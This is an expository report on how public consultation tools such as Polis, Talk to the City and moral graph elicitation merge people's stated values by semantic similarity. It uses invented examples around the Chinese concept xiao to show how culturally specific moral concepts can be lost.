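# Merging Values by Semantic Similarity and the Loss of Culturally Specific Moral Concepts

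## What it means to merge values by similarity of meaning

Some organisations that build or study AI systems now ask the public what those systems should care about. The answers arrive as free text, sometimes thousands of them, and someone has to reduce them to a list short enough to use. One way is to merge them by semantic similarity, using software that estimates how close two entries are in meaning and replaces them with one if they are close enough. Engineers call this step deduplication.

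In this report, a value is something a person treats as important in itself when choosing. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives the example of someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend. The restaurant has to be open, and it should allow the intimacy that the person values in friendship. Only the intimacy is a value, because the person doesn't care about opening hours for their own sake.

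Problems arise when the entries come from different moral traditions. A moral concept is culture-specific if its correct use depends on the practices of a particular tradition and at least one other language has no single word for it. Software that looks for synonyms may pair such a concept with the English word closest in meaning. This report examines whether existing tools do this and how much it matters if they do.

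### Why a tool has to decide which entries are the same

On Polis, an open-source platform for public consultation, participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's, and votes are counted separately for each statement. Anthropic used it with roughly a thousand US adults to draft a founding document for a language model. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and found that the median participant voted on 93% of the statements when only a small set was open to voting. In open-ended conversations, where participants can vote on most of what others propose, the median was about 15%. If one idea appears in two wordings in an open-ended conversation, some people vote on the first and others on the second, so each tally has fewer votes than it might have.

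The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation*, a guide for people who run Polis conversations, advises them to reject duplicate statements. For example, if a conversation already includes a statement that traffic management needs to improve, the moderator should reject a second one complaining that it has been really bad. But the guide says to accept both statements if they differ subtly in meaning and intent. The moderator therefore has to judge each time whether a difference in wording is also a difference in meaning.

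In social choice theory, the study of voting rules, clones are options that voters rank alike against every other option. A good rule should give the same result whether or not an option has clones. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates the problem with a group choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant. Suppose six of ten friends want Chinese food. If the ballot lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant separately and each person has one vote, the six may split evenly between the floors, and the Indian restaurant wins with four votes.

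Duplicates can also help the option they copy. Suppose instead that six friends want Indian food and four want Chinese, and that the ballot lists the Indian restaurant once but the Chinese restaurant twice, as ground floor and upper floor. Everyone ranks all three options, with two points for a first place and one for a second, and everyone slightly prefers the ground floor to the upper floor. The ground floor gets 14 points and the Indian restaurant 12, so the minority's choice wins because it was listed twice.

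Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that a related weakness affects a standard method of training language models on human preferences, in which people choose between pairs of answers. Adding near-duplicate answers to the data can significantly change the preferences the model learns. Their remedy keeps the duplicates and gives each less weight, but it still needs a measure of how close two answers are. They count two options as approximate clones only if the options are close on that measure and all the people judging them value them very similarly. Two descriptions of a moral duty could meet the first condition but not the second.

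### How closeness in meaning becomes a number

The usual measure starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts used in similar ways lie close together. Durstewitz (2026) explains in *Concept Representations in Vector Space* that models that embed whole sentences learn from large collections of text and then from human judgments of similarity. The list can be treated as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and the arrow's direction carries the information. No single number in the list has a readable meaning.

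Cosine similarity compares two such directions. For embeddings *u* and *v* it is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when both arrows point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. For example, the arrows for (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their similarity is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

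Whether two entries with a similarity of 0.8 are merged depends on the merge threshold, the score above which a designer counts two entries as the same. Thresholds vary considerably between fields. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) uses a hand-chosen threshold of 0.85, noting that a lower one risks conflating distinct items and a higher one leaves near-duplicates in place. For a collection of mathematical problems, *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) tried several values on a small sample and chose 0.75 as the best balance between these two errors. *A Geometric Profile of Semantic Information in Text* (2026) reports that distinct sentences in book chapters almost never reach 0.90, so a threshold there would remove almost nothing. It recommends 0.70 for ordinary prose as a compromise, because passages with a single idea do better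 at about 0.60 and passages with several at about 0.75.

None of these projects dealt with moral values, and different embedding models score similarity on different scales, so the figures shouldn't be applied to values directly. They show that the right threshold depends on the material. Even with a well-chosen threshold, a score above it only makes a match more likely. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines how often reworded test questions appear in the data that models learn from. Across 128,408 pairs of texts, the share of true duplicates rose almost steadily with cosine similarity, from under 1% at scores below about 0.35. The authors call the measure a useful but imperfect proxy.

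Once a tool has scored pairs for similarity, it needs a rule for forming groups. Clustering means sorting items into groups whose members are more like one another than like the rest. The simplest rule links every pair that scores above the threshold, then puts all items connected by links, directly or through other items, into one group. The semiconductor project uses this rule.

Some tools add a model judge, a language model that receives two entries and decides whether they express the same value. Klingefjord and colleagues use embeddings to find likely matches, then have a judge decide using written criteria. One criterion is that a person told to attend to what the first entry describes would attend to exactly the same things as a person following the second. This kind of judge has no numerical threshold, but the wording of its instructions also affects how many entries are merged. Changing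 "exactly the same things" to "broadly the same things", for example, would lead to more merging.

### A worked example: xiao and three neighbours

English translators usually render the Chinese word *xiao* as "filial piety". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucius*, the term at first described only sacrifice to ancestors and later also covered how people treat living parents. Confucius used it for both, telling a disciple that it meant serving one's parents in a ritually proper way while they live, and burying them and sacrificing to them in the same way after they die. *An Orderly Description of the Acts of Filial Piety*, a chapter of the *Classic of Filial Piety* in James Legge's translation on the Chinese Text Project, lists five services a filial son owes his parents. While they live, he shows reverence in daily conduct, gives pleasure in providing for them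 and feels anxiety when they are ill. After they die, he grieves in mourning and is solemn in sacrifice.

*How Strong is Your Love for Your Parents?* argues against equating xiao with natural family affection. On its reading of the Confucians, filial rituals are supposed to foster affection between parent and child. If so, a description of xiao that lists duties but omits these rituals leaves out part of how people come to have the virtue.

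Now suppose a hundred people each name one value. Twenty name xiao and explain that it includes ritual duties to dead parents, thirty write "respect for parents", twenty-five write "honouring your mother and father", and twenty-five write "family loyalty". Assume that "respect for parents" and "honouring your mother and father" express the same value, and that xiao and family loyalty are two other values. A correct count would then be 55 for respect for parents, 20 for xiao and 25 for family loyalty. These counts and the similarities below are invented.

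| Invented cosine similarity | Respect for parents | Honouring your mother and father | Family loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Respect for parents | – | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Honouring your mother and father | – | – | 0.60 |

The tool can make two kinds of error. It can merge two distinct values (a false merge) or fail to merge two wordings of the same value (a missed merge). The next table shows the groups that form when the tool links every pair whose similarity is above the threshold.

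| Threshold | Groups | People counted with "respect for parents" (correct: 55) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Four separate entries | 30 | Missed merge of "respect" and "honouring" |
| 0.80 | Xiao with "respect"; the other two separate | 50 | False merge and missed merge |
| 0.70 | All four together | 100 | False merges |

The high threshold keeps xiao separate but splits the support for respect between two entries. The low one combines that support but also merges everything else into the same entry. A threshold in between produces both errors. Its total of 50 is close to the correct 55, but it includes twenty people who meant something different and omits twenty-five who meant the same. No other threshold would work in this example, because xiao scores closer to "respect for parents" (0.84) than "honouring your mother and father" does (0.78), so any threshold low enough to make the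 right merge also makes the wrong one. If the invented scores had placed the two English phrases nearest each other, a threshold just below their score would have worked. Experiments are needed to find out how real models order such pairs.

At a threshold of 0.70, xiao and family loyalty fall in the same group even though their similarity is only 0.58, because each is close enough to "respect for parents". This is called chaining. With thousands of entries, a chain can grow so long that its two ends are far apart, even though each entry is close to the next. A stricter rule, which admits an entry to a group only if it is close to every member, would keep family loyalty out here. It would still group xiao with the two English phrases, because the three similarities among them all exceed 0.70.

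A model judge might do better than similarity scores. If asked whether someone who follows xiao attends to exactly the same things as someone who respects their parents, it could keep the two values separate because xiao involves mourning and sacrifice. It could also treat those as details and merge the values, and the similarity scores don't show which it would do.

Merging values requires deciding which entries are really the same, and that depends on what the list is for. Scholars of filial piety differ on a related question. *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety* contrasts Chinese filial norms, which include mutual expectations between parent and child, social structure and power, with the narrower notion common among Western scholars, a one-way expectation that adult children will support their ageing parents. Bedford and Yeh (2021), in *Evolution of the Conceptualization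 of Filial Piety in the Global Context*, prefer to focus on a universal psychological mechanism underlying the norms, with an authoritarian and a reciprocal motivation towards one's parents. Merging xiao with respect for parents is clearly an error if the list is meant to show which duties people recognise, but it might not be if the list is meant to show their underlying motives.

A missed merge is also easier to notice than a false merge. Both entries remain on the list after a missed merge, so a reader can see that they mean much the same thing, though by then the split may have kept the value from ranking among the most popular. A false merge removes one entry from the list, and unless the tool keeps the original texts, nobody can tell that it was ever there.

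### Four points at which a concept can be lost

Merging is only one of the steps between a person's words and a finished list of values. A concept may lose its distinctive part before or after the merge.

Values can be merged in translation, before the tool compares them. If a participant writes in Chinese and the tool works in English, a human or machine translator has to replace xiao with an English phrase. "Filial piety" keeps the reference to a tradition, at least for readers who know the phrase, while "respect for parents" drops it. If the translator chooses "respect for parents", the tool cannot distinguish xiao from respect for parents, because it receives the same English words for both, with a similarity of exactly 1. How much moral meaning is kept in translation is therefore a separate question from how well the similarity measure works.

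In some tools, a language model next writes up the interview as a short statement. Klingefjord and colleagues print an interview with a Christian participant about how a chatbot should answer a question on abortion. The model drafted a card entitled "Religious Adherence", which said the chatbot should help users keep to their own religious beliefs. The participant objected that this held only for Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The model defended the general wording, and the participant finally accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians". The general wording had turned a conviction about one true faith into a principle about every user's faith. This interview was in English. When a participant speaks another language, a multilingual model may also pass through English internally and shift the concept, even though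 no English appears in the text.

The merge depends on whether embeddings and model judges can distinguish a moral concept from closely related ones. Even identical wording does not guarantee identical meaning. Durstewitz cites evidence that people often mean markedly different things by the same word, and comparing phrases alone will not detect that.

Last, somebody has to name the group. Even if the group keeps every original entry, the published summary might show only "Respect for parents", and most readers will see nothing else. This difficulty also arises when people group values without software. For *Charting the Moral Universe* (2026), a study of ethics in data visualisation, three researchers condensed 20 interview transcripts into 68 values and sorted these by hand into nine clusters, discussing the placements until they all agreed. They acknowledge that they brought their own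 interpretative lens to the material. A name also has to come from some language. It is uncertain how much moral words differ in meaning between languages, but if they do, no English name for the group will fit the twenty people who wrote xiao as well as it fits the others.

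## How Polis, Talk to the City and moral graph elicitation group what people say

Polis, Talk to the City and moral graph elicitation all condense free text, but they depend on similarity of meaning to different degrees. Polis groups people by their votes, and wording matters at only a few points. Talk to the City uses a language model to sort what people say by topic. Moral graph elicitation depends on similarity most, because it uses a model to match values that mean the same thing and replace each set with one card before anyone votes.

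### Polis groups people by how they vote

Polis records votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, explain how the software turns this table into opinion groups. Several of them work at The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis.

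The first step is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which participants' votes differ most. Polis uses two of these directions as the axes of a map and places every participant on it. The second step is k-means clustering, which starts with a few centre points and assigns each participant to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members and reassigns the participants, repeating this until the groups stop changing.

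Neither step uses the text of the statements. When the designers built Polis around 2012, they left out language software because they thought it was too unreliable to capture nuance in short texts. Votes were also easier to explain.

An invented conversation with six participants shows how this affects a concept like xiao.

| | "Respect your parents" | "Honour your mother and father" | "Make offerings to parents who have died" |
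|---|---|---|---|
| Participants 1 to 3 | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Participants 4 to 6 | Agree | Agree | Disagree |

Everyone votes the same way on the first two statements, so the participants differ only on the statement about offerings. Polis would put participants 1 to 3 in one group and 4 to 6 in another. An embedding model might score the offerings statement as very close to "respect your parents", but Polis doesn't use that score. It groups people by their votes and doesn't merge statements, even the first two, which have identical votes.

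A concept can still drop out of the results. Polis reports the statements that best distinguish the groups, and also those that all groups tend to support. For the second list it uses a measure called group-aware consensus. For a statement *s*, this multiplies together the estimated probability of agreement in each opinion group *g*:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

If the probability is simply the share of "agree" votes, "respect your parents" scores 1 × 1 = 1 and the statement about offerings scores 1 × 0 = 0. The offerings would feature prominently in a description of the first group but could never appear on a list of shared principles. The concept is excluded because nobody in the second group agreed with the statement, not because of similarity in meaning.

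The map's quality also depends on the votes. In a large conversation, more than 90% of the table may be empty because most participants vote on fewer than 100 of what may be thousands of statements. Polis selects which statements to show at random, favoring those that help to place people on the map, have a lot of agreement, attract few "pass" votes or are new. In an American conversation, a statement that used the word xiao would probably attract many passes from people who had never heard of it, and Polis would then show it to fewer people.

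*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* argues that tools built around discrete statements and votes make little use of what contributions mean, and may miss the reasoning behind them. For example, two people can agree with "respect your parents" for reasons that have almost nothing in common, but their votes will be identical.

### Where wording enters a Polis conversation

Moderation is the main step that requires someone to compare meanings. The Computational Democracy Project's guide tells moderators to reject duplicates, but Small and colleagues came to oppose this in 2023 and now want moderators to remove only abusive content. They argue that it isn't obvious how similar two statements have to be to count as duplicates, and that a moderator who applies the threshold inconsistently can bias the results. Checking for duplicates is also slow, because moderators have to compare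 each new statement with all the earlier ones.

Their other reason is that small changes in framing can greatly change how people react to a position, and members of marginalised communities may phrase things in ways that don't resonate with a moderator from the mainstream. If the moderator treats a more familiar phrasing as equivalent, the unfamiliar one disappears. In the example above, a moderator who rejected the statement about offerings as a repetition of "respect your parents" would remove the only statement on which the six participants disagreed.

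If every duplicate is kept, participants get tired of voting on the same idea and may leave before they reach less common ones. Duplicates also distort the map, because an issue with many similar statements has more influence on the principal components. Suppose two issues are equally divisive, and votes on one are unrelated to votes on the other. If the first appears in three wordings that attract identical votes and the second appears in only one, the first contributes three times as much variation, and the main axis of the map will reflect the first issue.

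Small and colleagues suggest giving votes on a statement less weight when it closely resembles other statements. This is gentler than deleting similar statements, since all of them would stay in the conversation. But similarity of meaning would then affect how Polis groups people, and a culture-specific statement wrongly classified as a copy would count for less.

They had already found that the embeddings they tried captured a statement's topic but not its stance, so a claim and its negation got almost identical embeddings. On that measure alone, "children owe their dead parents offerings" and "children owe their dead parents no offerings" would look like duplicates. They propose correcting for this with the votes or with a language model's judgment.

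Another proposal would use the wording of statements to predict missing votes and fill the gaps in the vote table. The team gave a language model a participant's earlier votes and asked whether that person would agree with a further statement. The model's probabilities were close to perfectly calibrated, so when it put the chance of agreement at 90%, people agreed about 90% of the time. However, the team warns that such predictions may systematically misrepresent groups whose views don't follow the usual ideological lines. A religious or ethnic minority with its own moral vocabulary could easily be such a group.

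Translation could also affect the table. Small and colleagues expect language models to translate multilingual conversations that are too large for human translators, who would only spot-check the results. If a model translated xiao as "respect for parents", Polis would count votes on xiao and votes on respect for parents in a single column.

### How Anthropic's researchers merged statements by hand

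Small and colleagues describe Polis as a general tool. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, the Anthropic project mentioned earlier, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used it to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model. They had to decide which statements meant the same thing.

The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, partly to reduce repetition. Moderators then cut the number of statements to 275. They removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, so repetition accounts for only part of the drop. They reworded statements instead of deleting them where they could.

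Polis had found two opinion groups from the votes, and the researchers then selected the statements with the highest group-aware consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The last statement to qualify scored 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group if support is equal (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.723). A statement that only a fifth of each group agreed with would score 0.04. The measure protects a minority if it forms its own opinion group, but not if its members are thinly spread across both groups.

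Three of the researchers then merged the remaining statements. They worked independently and settled disagreements by consensus, without using embeddings or a model judge. They wanted to stop an idea from gaining extra weight in training merely because several people had submitted it. The published list of merges shows that they treated similar statements quite differently.

| What participants had submitted | What the researchers kept | Effect on the content |
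|---|---|---|
| One statement asking for an understandable AI, another for clear and concise answers | One sentence containing both requests | Nothing lost |
| "The AI must be fair and impartial" and "The AI should be fair" | The first statement only | Support for fairness becomes support for impartiality |
| Thirteen statements about reliability and honesty | Eight statements | Not lying stays separate from telling the truth |

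Joining two statements with "and" is the safest of these, because a reader can still find both ideas in the result. Dropping one statement because another covers it is riskier. The researchers noted that "fair and impartial" subsumes "fair", which is logically true, since anything fair and impartial is fair. But someone who thinks fairness sometimes requires special consideration for people in need, or for one's own family, could agree with "fair" and reject "fair and impartial".

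Even the safe kind of merge changes what people endorsed. Participants voted before the merging, so they never voted on the combined sentences. Someone who had agreed that the AI should be kind was then represented by a principle that also calls for honesty, objectivity and helpfulness. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that merging was one of several steps that gave them discretion and could have made the principles less representative of what the public wanted.

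They also published the list of merges along with the anonymised input, which makes their choices unusually easy to inspect. One entry in the list gives a merged sentence about accepting people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds, but the statements printed beside it are about asking users for clarification. The same statements appear again in the next entry, where they belong, so this looks like a copying error. To find out what participants said about accepting other people, a reader would have to go back to the anonymised input.

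These were all short English statements by US adults about how a chatbot should behave. The fairness example shows that careful people can change a value's content while removing duplicates, even within one language, but it doesn't show how often they would do so with concepts from a tradition none of them knew well.

### Talk to the City sorts claims under topics

Talk to the City is an open-source tool for material that nobody has voted on, such as interviews, surveys, forum posts and chat messages. According to its *tttc-turbo documentation*, which covers a version called Turbo, the software converts this material into "atomic" claims, each a single point separated from whatever else the person said. It sorts the claims into topics and subtopics and presents them as a report.

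In Turbo, users build the process by connecting steps. In the Talk to the City guide, users feed the responses and the output of the "Cluster Extraction" step into the "Argument Extraction" step, so the tool forms the groups before it extracts the arguments. A "Merge" step then passes the results of both to the report.

The main code repository, AIObjectives' *Talk to the City*, describes the tool as organising similar claims into a nested tree of topics and subtopics with the help of a language model. GainForest's adapted version, also called *Talk to the City*, starts from a file or spreadsheet of survey responses, as Turbo does. This design groups claims almost entirely by meaning, because there are no votes to show whether people treat two claims differently.

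Grouping claims under a shared topic loses less information than merging them. If a claim about respecting parents and another about offerings to the dead both appear under "Family" in the report, readers can still see each one, even if the heading hides the difference.

The division into atomic claims could do more damage. A participant might write that xiao means caring for your parents while they live, mourning them properly and continuing to make offerings to them. A model might turn this into three claims and file the first under care for the elderly and the other two under religion. The report would include each part accurately but omit the participant's view that they belong to a single duty, so a reader would find only one more person in favour of looking after elderly parents and one more in favour of religious ritual.

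Setting up the topics before sorting the claims adds a further risk, because a less common concept is less likely to get a topic of its own. If only one person in a thousand mentions ancestors, the model may not create a topic for them, and a claim about them then has to go under a broader heading.

### What happens when a model writes the summary

Few officials will read thousands of claims or statements, so they need summaries, which language models increasingly write. Small and colleagues tried this with Anthropic's Claude on a 2018 Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which about 2,000 of the city's 65,000 residents took part. Claude divided the residents' comments into topics and grouped the topics under broader headings. It put "Marginalized groups" under safety, health and environment, alongside pollution and animal control. Small and colleagues say the topics matched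 what they expected from analysing the conversation by hand, but a resident who had written about discrimination might not have expected this grouping.

In an early summary, Claude reported that a group mostly disagreed with comments on the opioid crisis but didn't make clear which side of the issue the group was on. A later model, which could read all the comments at once, did noticeably better. The team still wants people to check such summaries. It suggests having a model score how well the summary represents each comment, so that a human editor can see which comments were neglected. It also suggests showing the summary to the participants.

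*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced the DeliberationBank dataset. For each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, a different group of 300 people wrote their opinions, giving 3,000 in total. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion of their own, then rated a machine-written summary on how well it represented that opinion and on how informative, neutral and suitable for making policy it was.

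The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on these ratings to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They used it to evaluate summaries by 18 language models and found that the models tended to under-represent minority positions.

That result depends on how good the predictions are. DeliberationJudge's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's own ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The best general-purpose model tested on the same task reached about 0.20. DeliberationJudge's individual predictions can still be far off, so a consistent pattern across 18 models is more convincing than any single score.

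All the DeliberationBank participants lived in the United States, and the study was about minority opinions rather than culture-specific concepts. Someone who opposes a popular policy can explain why in words that everyone else uses. A person who writes about xiao in an American consultation is likely to be in the minority and to use a concept that most other participants lack. We might reasonably expect that person's views to be represented even worse in summaries, but the DeliberationBank data can't confirm this.

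### Moral graph elicitation: how a card becomes canonical

Klingefjord and colleagues raise a different objection to Polis, that two people who agree with the same comment may not have the same value in mind. In their alternative, a chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult question put to an AI system. One question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and a third asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

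The chatbot tries to get past slogans by asking what the participant pays attention to when making a choice of this kind. The answers become a list of what Klingefjord and colleagues call attentional policies, leaving out anything that matters only as a means to an end. This list is the main part of a values card, which also has a title and a short summary.

This format is designed to separate values that share a name. The paper shows three cards that could all be called "honesty". The first is about the strength of one's evidence and the limits of one's knowledge, the second is about how the listener might misunderstand, and the third is about whether one's words feel true to oneself. A tool that collected single words would have counted all three as one value.

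With several hundred participants, many cards will overlap. An appendix to the paper sets out how the tool removes duplicates:

1. It keeps a pool of canonical cards, which is empty at the start.
2. After each interview, a model writes a custom card for the participant. The tool searches the pool for canonical cards with similar embeddings.
3. A language model then decides whether any of these could be the same value.
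4. If it finds a match, the participant sees the canonical card and says how well it represents what they care about. If it finds none, the custom card joins the pool and becomes canonical.

The search in the second step uses only the attentional policies, not the title or summary. This is sensible if the aim is to look past labels, since two cards won't match merely because both are called "Honesty". But the name of a culture-specific concept may carry a good deal of information. If the policies on a card titled "Xiao" mentioned only gratitude, care and obedience, the title would be its only link to the tradition, and the search would ignore it. Whether the tool can distinguish that card from "respect for parents" therefore depends on whether the interviewer got the participant to talk about mourning and sacrifice, and whether the model included those details in the policies.

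The judge in the third step has four criteria, and may merge two cards only if they meet all of them:

- People told to follow one card would pay attention to exactly the same things as people told to follow the other.
- Someone who had expressed one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The two cards are about equally detailed.
- The people behind the cards would regard any difference between the lists as an oversight, and would agree to update both cards to match.

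These rules are strict as written. A card for xiao that includes sacrifices to dead parents and a card for respect that doesn't would fail the first criterion because of the sacrifices, and the second because the person who described xiao would find something missing. They would also fail the fourth, unless people who had written about respect for parents would agree that they had simply forgotten to mention sacrifice. A judge that follows the rules should therefore keep the two cards separate.

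It is harder to say whether a model applies the criteria as written. The second and fourth require it to predict how people would react to a text. The DeliberationBank researchers gave models a similar task, rating how well a summary represented someone's opinion, and the better models' ratings correlated with people's own at only about 0.30 to 0.35. Comparing two short cards may well be easier than judging a summary of many opinions, so this result doesn't prove that the model fails as a judge, but it is a reason to test it.

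Participants provide only a limited check on the matching. According to the appendix, they don't see their custom card straight away. If there is a match, they see the canonical card and have to judge it without their own version beside it. Someone who had talked about offerings might read a well-written card about respecting parents, recognise most of it and approve. The main text describes the process somewhat differently. There, participants can edit a card until they are satisfied, and the printed interview about "Religious Adherence" shows a participant arguing over a draft. Either way, only the new participant is consulted. Whoever wrote the canonical card isn't asked whether the new participant shares their value, although the fourth criterion concerns both of them.

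### The first wording wins

The pool starts empty, so the first version of a value to arrive becomes the canonical card, and later versions that match it disappear. Klingefjord and colleagues don't choose the clearest or most typical wording.

If the judge wrongly treats xiao and respect for parents as the same, only the one that arrives first survives. If the order of arrival is random, the rarer concept is usually the one lost. With twenty people describing xiao and thirty describing respect, as in the earlier example, xiao has a 20 in 50 (40%) chance of arriving first, in which case the thirty would be represented by a card that mentions sacrifices to the dead. If only one person described xiao and thirty described respect, the chance of xiao arriving first would fall to 1 in 31, about 3%.

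The order in which people finish their interviews can also change the number of cards. A judge might merge xiao with respect for parents, and respect for parents with family loyalty, but not xiao with family loyalty. If respect for parents arrives first, it absorbs the other two, leaving one card. If xiao and family loyalty arrive first, both become canonical and respect for parents joins one of them, leaving two cards.

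The method does avoid the chaining described earlier, because each new card has to match a canonical card directly, not just a card already merged into it.

### Why an absorbed value can't win

The canonical cards then go into a moral graph, which shows the values participants consider wiser than others in a given context. A language model picks out pairs of cards in which the second value could plausibly be a wiser version of the first. For each pair, it writes a story about someone who moves from the first value to the second. Every participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If most of those asked about a story say yes, the graph gains an arrow, or edge, from the first card to the second.

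To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, a method developed to rank web pages. A card scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring cards. So if some people think A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, both judgments raise D's score.

Similarity of meaning affects this stage too. The model's grouping of related cards determines which comparisons are possible, and the tool selects each participant's three stories by how close they are, in cosine distance, to that participant's own value. More fundamentally, only canonical cards receive stories and votes. Once the tool has merged xiao into respect for parents, participants can no longer judge xiao wiser than respect for parents or any other value. In Polis, participants can still vote on an unpopular statement.

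Klingefjord and colleagues tried moral graph elicitation with 500 people chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The resulting graph had 85 cards and 100 edges. Since 97% of participants got as far as a card, there were about 485 custom cards before deduplication if each person produced one. Roughly 400 of those people, or four in five, therefore ended up with a card first written for somebody else, although 95% of participants later said that their deduplicated card represented them well. The edges connect at most 100 of the 3,570 possible pairs of cards.

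One result from the trial shows how a value can benefit from having its own card. The researchers used a model to find 60 interviews in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These interviews produced 20 distinct values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came from 22% of the interviews. As more participants judged the stories, its card rose towards the top of the PageRank results but fell slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can identify relevant experience without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are.

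A small group's value can rise in this way only if it is still in the pool. The trial didn't test whether values from other moral traditions stay there, and Klingefjord and colleagues say it remains to be seen how well the interviews would work in countries such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. A participant there might describe a value that most others would consider wiser once they had read a story about it. If the judge matched that value to a more familiar card, the other participants would never read the story.

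## The case for merging: values are shared and participants can check the result

The practical argument for merging is that nobody can compare or vote on values until someone decides which entries are the same, and that participants can object if the decision is wrong. Defenders of merging don't have to claim that every tradition holds the same values, but they can draw on philosophers who think moral traditions have enough in common for a person from one to recognise the values of another.

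### Why hundreds of separate cards are hard to compare

In the trial of moral graph elicitation, 500 people judged three stories each, giving at most 1,500 judgments. If all of these had been about the 100 pairs of cards that became edges in the graph, each pair would have had 15 readers. Without merging, there would have been about 485 cards instead of 85. If the number of pairs had grown in proportion, to about 570, each would have had two or three readers, too few to show what a population thinks.

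Recruiting more people wouldn't solve this. Each new participant would add three judgments but also a new card, so the number of readers per pair would stay the same. With merging, most newcomers join an existing card, and their judgments accumulate. Klingefjord and colleagues want a method whose results improve as more people take part, and it is hard to see how theirs could if every card stayed separate.

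Merging also shows which people share a value. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a value used to train a model should be attributable to a group, and that anyone should be able to verify who belongs to the group and where its boundaries lie. This works only if the values are specific. In a July 2024 talk, Klingefjord said that two people may both name freedom but have entirely different conceptions of it. A more specific criterion from the trial is whether the chatbot can encourage a person to make their own choice without imposing any other agenda. Few people would say they reject freedom, but a priest who thinks a frightened teenager needs firm guidance might well reject this criterion.

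A card made up of such criteria gives a model judge more information than a single word does. If the judge followed its strict instructions, it would merge far fewer cards than a tool that joined every pair above a similarity threshold.

### Understanding a value from another tradition

All this assumes that a person or a model can understand a card from an unfamiliar tradition well enough to compare it with others. An extreme relativist would deny that, arguing that each language has its own conceptual scheme, or way of organising experience, and that two schemes can differ so much that nothing in one has a counterpart in the other.

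Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that the idea of a wholly alien conceptual scheme makes no sense. He ties schemes to languages, so two people have different schemes only if neither can translate the other's language. A wholly alien scheme would then be a set of sentences that are largely true but that we can't translate. But to explain what it is for a foreign sentence to be true, we have to state its truth conditions in a language we understand. We have no grasp of truth independent of translation, so "true but untranslatable" doesn't describe anything we could identify.

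He also argues that we can't tell what someone means without some idea of what they believe, and vice versa. We can only start by assuming that they are right about most things. This is called the principle of charity. Suppose a friend with a clear view of a passing ketch calls it a yawl, which is a slightly different boat. The friend probably uses the word "yawl" differently from us. We can work this out only because we agree with the friend about nearly everything else in the scene.

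If Davidson is right, an English speaker can come to understand xiao. A values card can help, because it has room for a description. But it doesn't follow that English has a synonym for xiao. Davidson says that one language may have a simple predicate that no predicate in another language matches. He thinks we can make sense of such a gap because we can translate what surrounds it. He also warns against concluding that all speakers share one scheme, because if we can't intelligibly say that schemes differ, we can't intelligibly say that they are the same.

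Davidson's discussion of partial failures of translation also helps defenders of merging. One person may think that respecting your parents includes making offerings after their death, while another thinks it doesn't. We could say that they share a concept and disagree about what it requires, or that they have two concepts. Davidson holds that no general principle or evidence can force us to choose one description over the other. A defender could therefore say that xiao and respect for parents are one concept without making a demonstrable mistake about meaning. But the two people would still disagree about what to do for a dead parent, and a list meant to guide conduct would need to record that disagreement.

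### Common problems and common demands

People can understand a value without sharing it. In *Non-Relative Virtues*, Nussbaum (1987) makes a stronger claim about what traditions have in common, defending Aristotle against the view that virtues are purely local. On her reading, Aristotle starts with areas of experience that almost any human life includes, such as the fear of death, bodily appetites and the distribution of limited resources. He first defines a virtue as whatever it takes to choose and respond well in one of these areas, and people then argue about what that is.

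She compares this with thunder. People hear a noise in the clouds, name it and propose explanations. A story about Zeus and a scientific theory are rival accounts of the same noise. Similarly, two societies with different ideas of courage offer competing specifications of one virtue.

The comparison extends to xiao. Nussbaum's list of common human features includes the helplessness of infants and the knowledge that we will die. Confucians and Americans therefore both face the question of what children owe the people who raised them, even after those people die, and this is a good reason to treat their answers as comparable.

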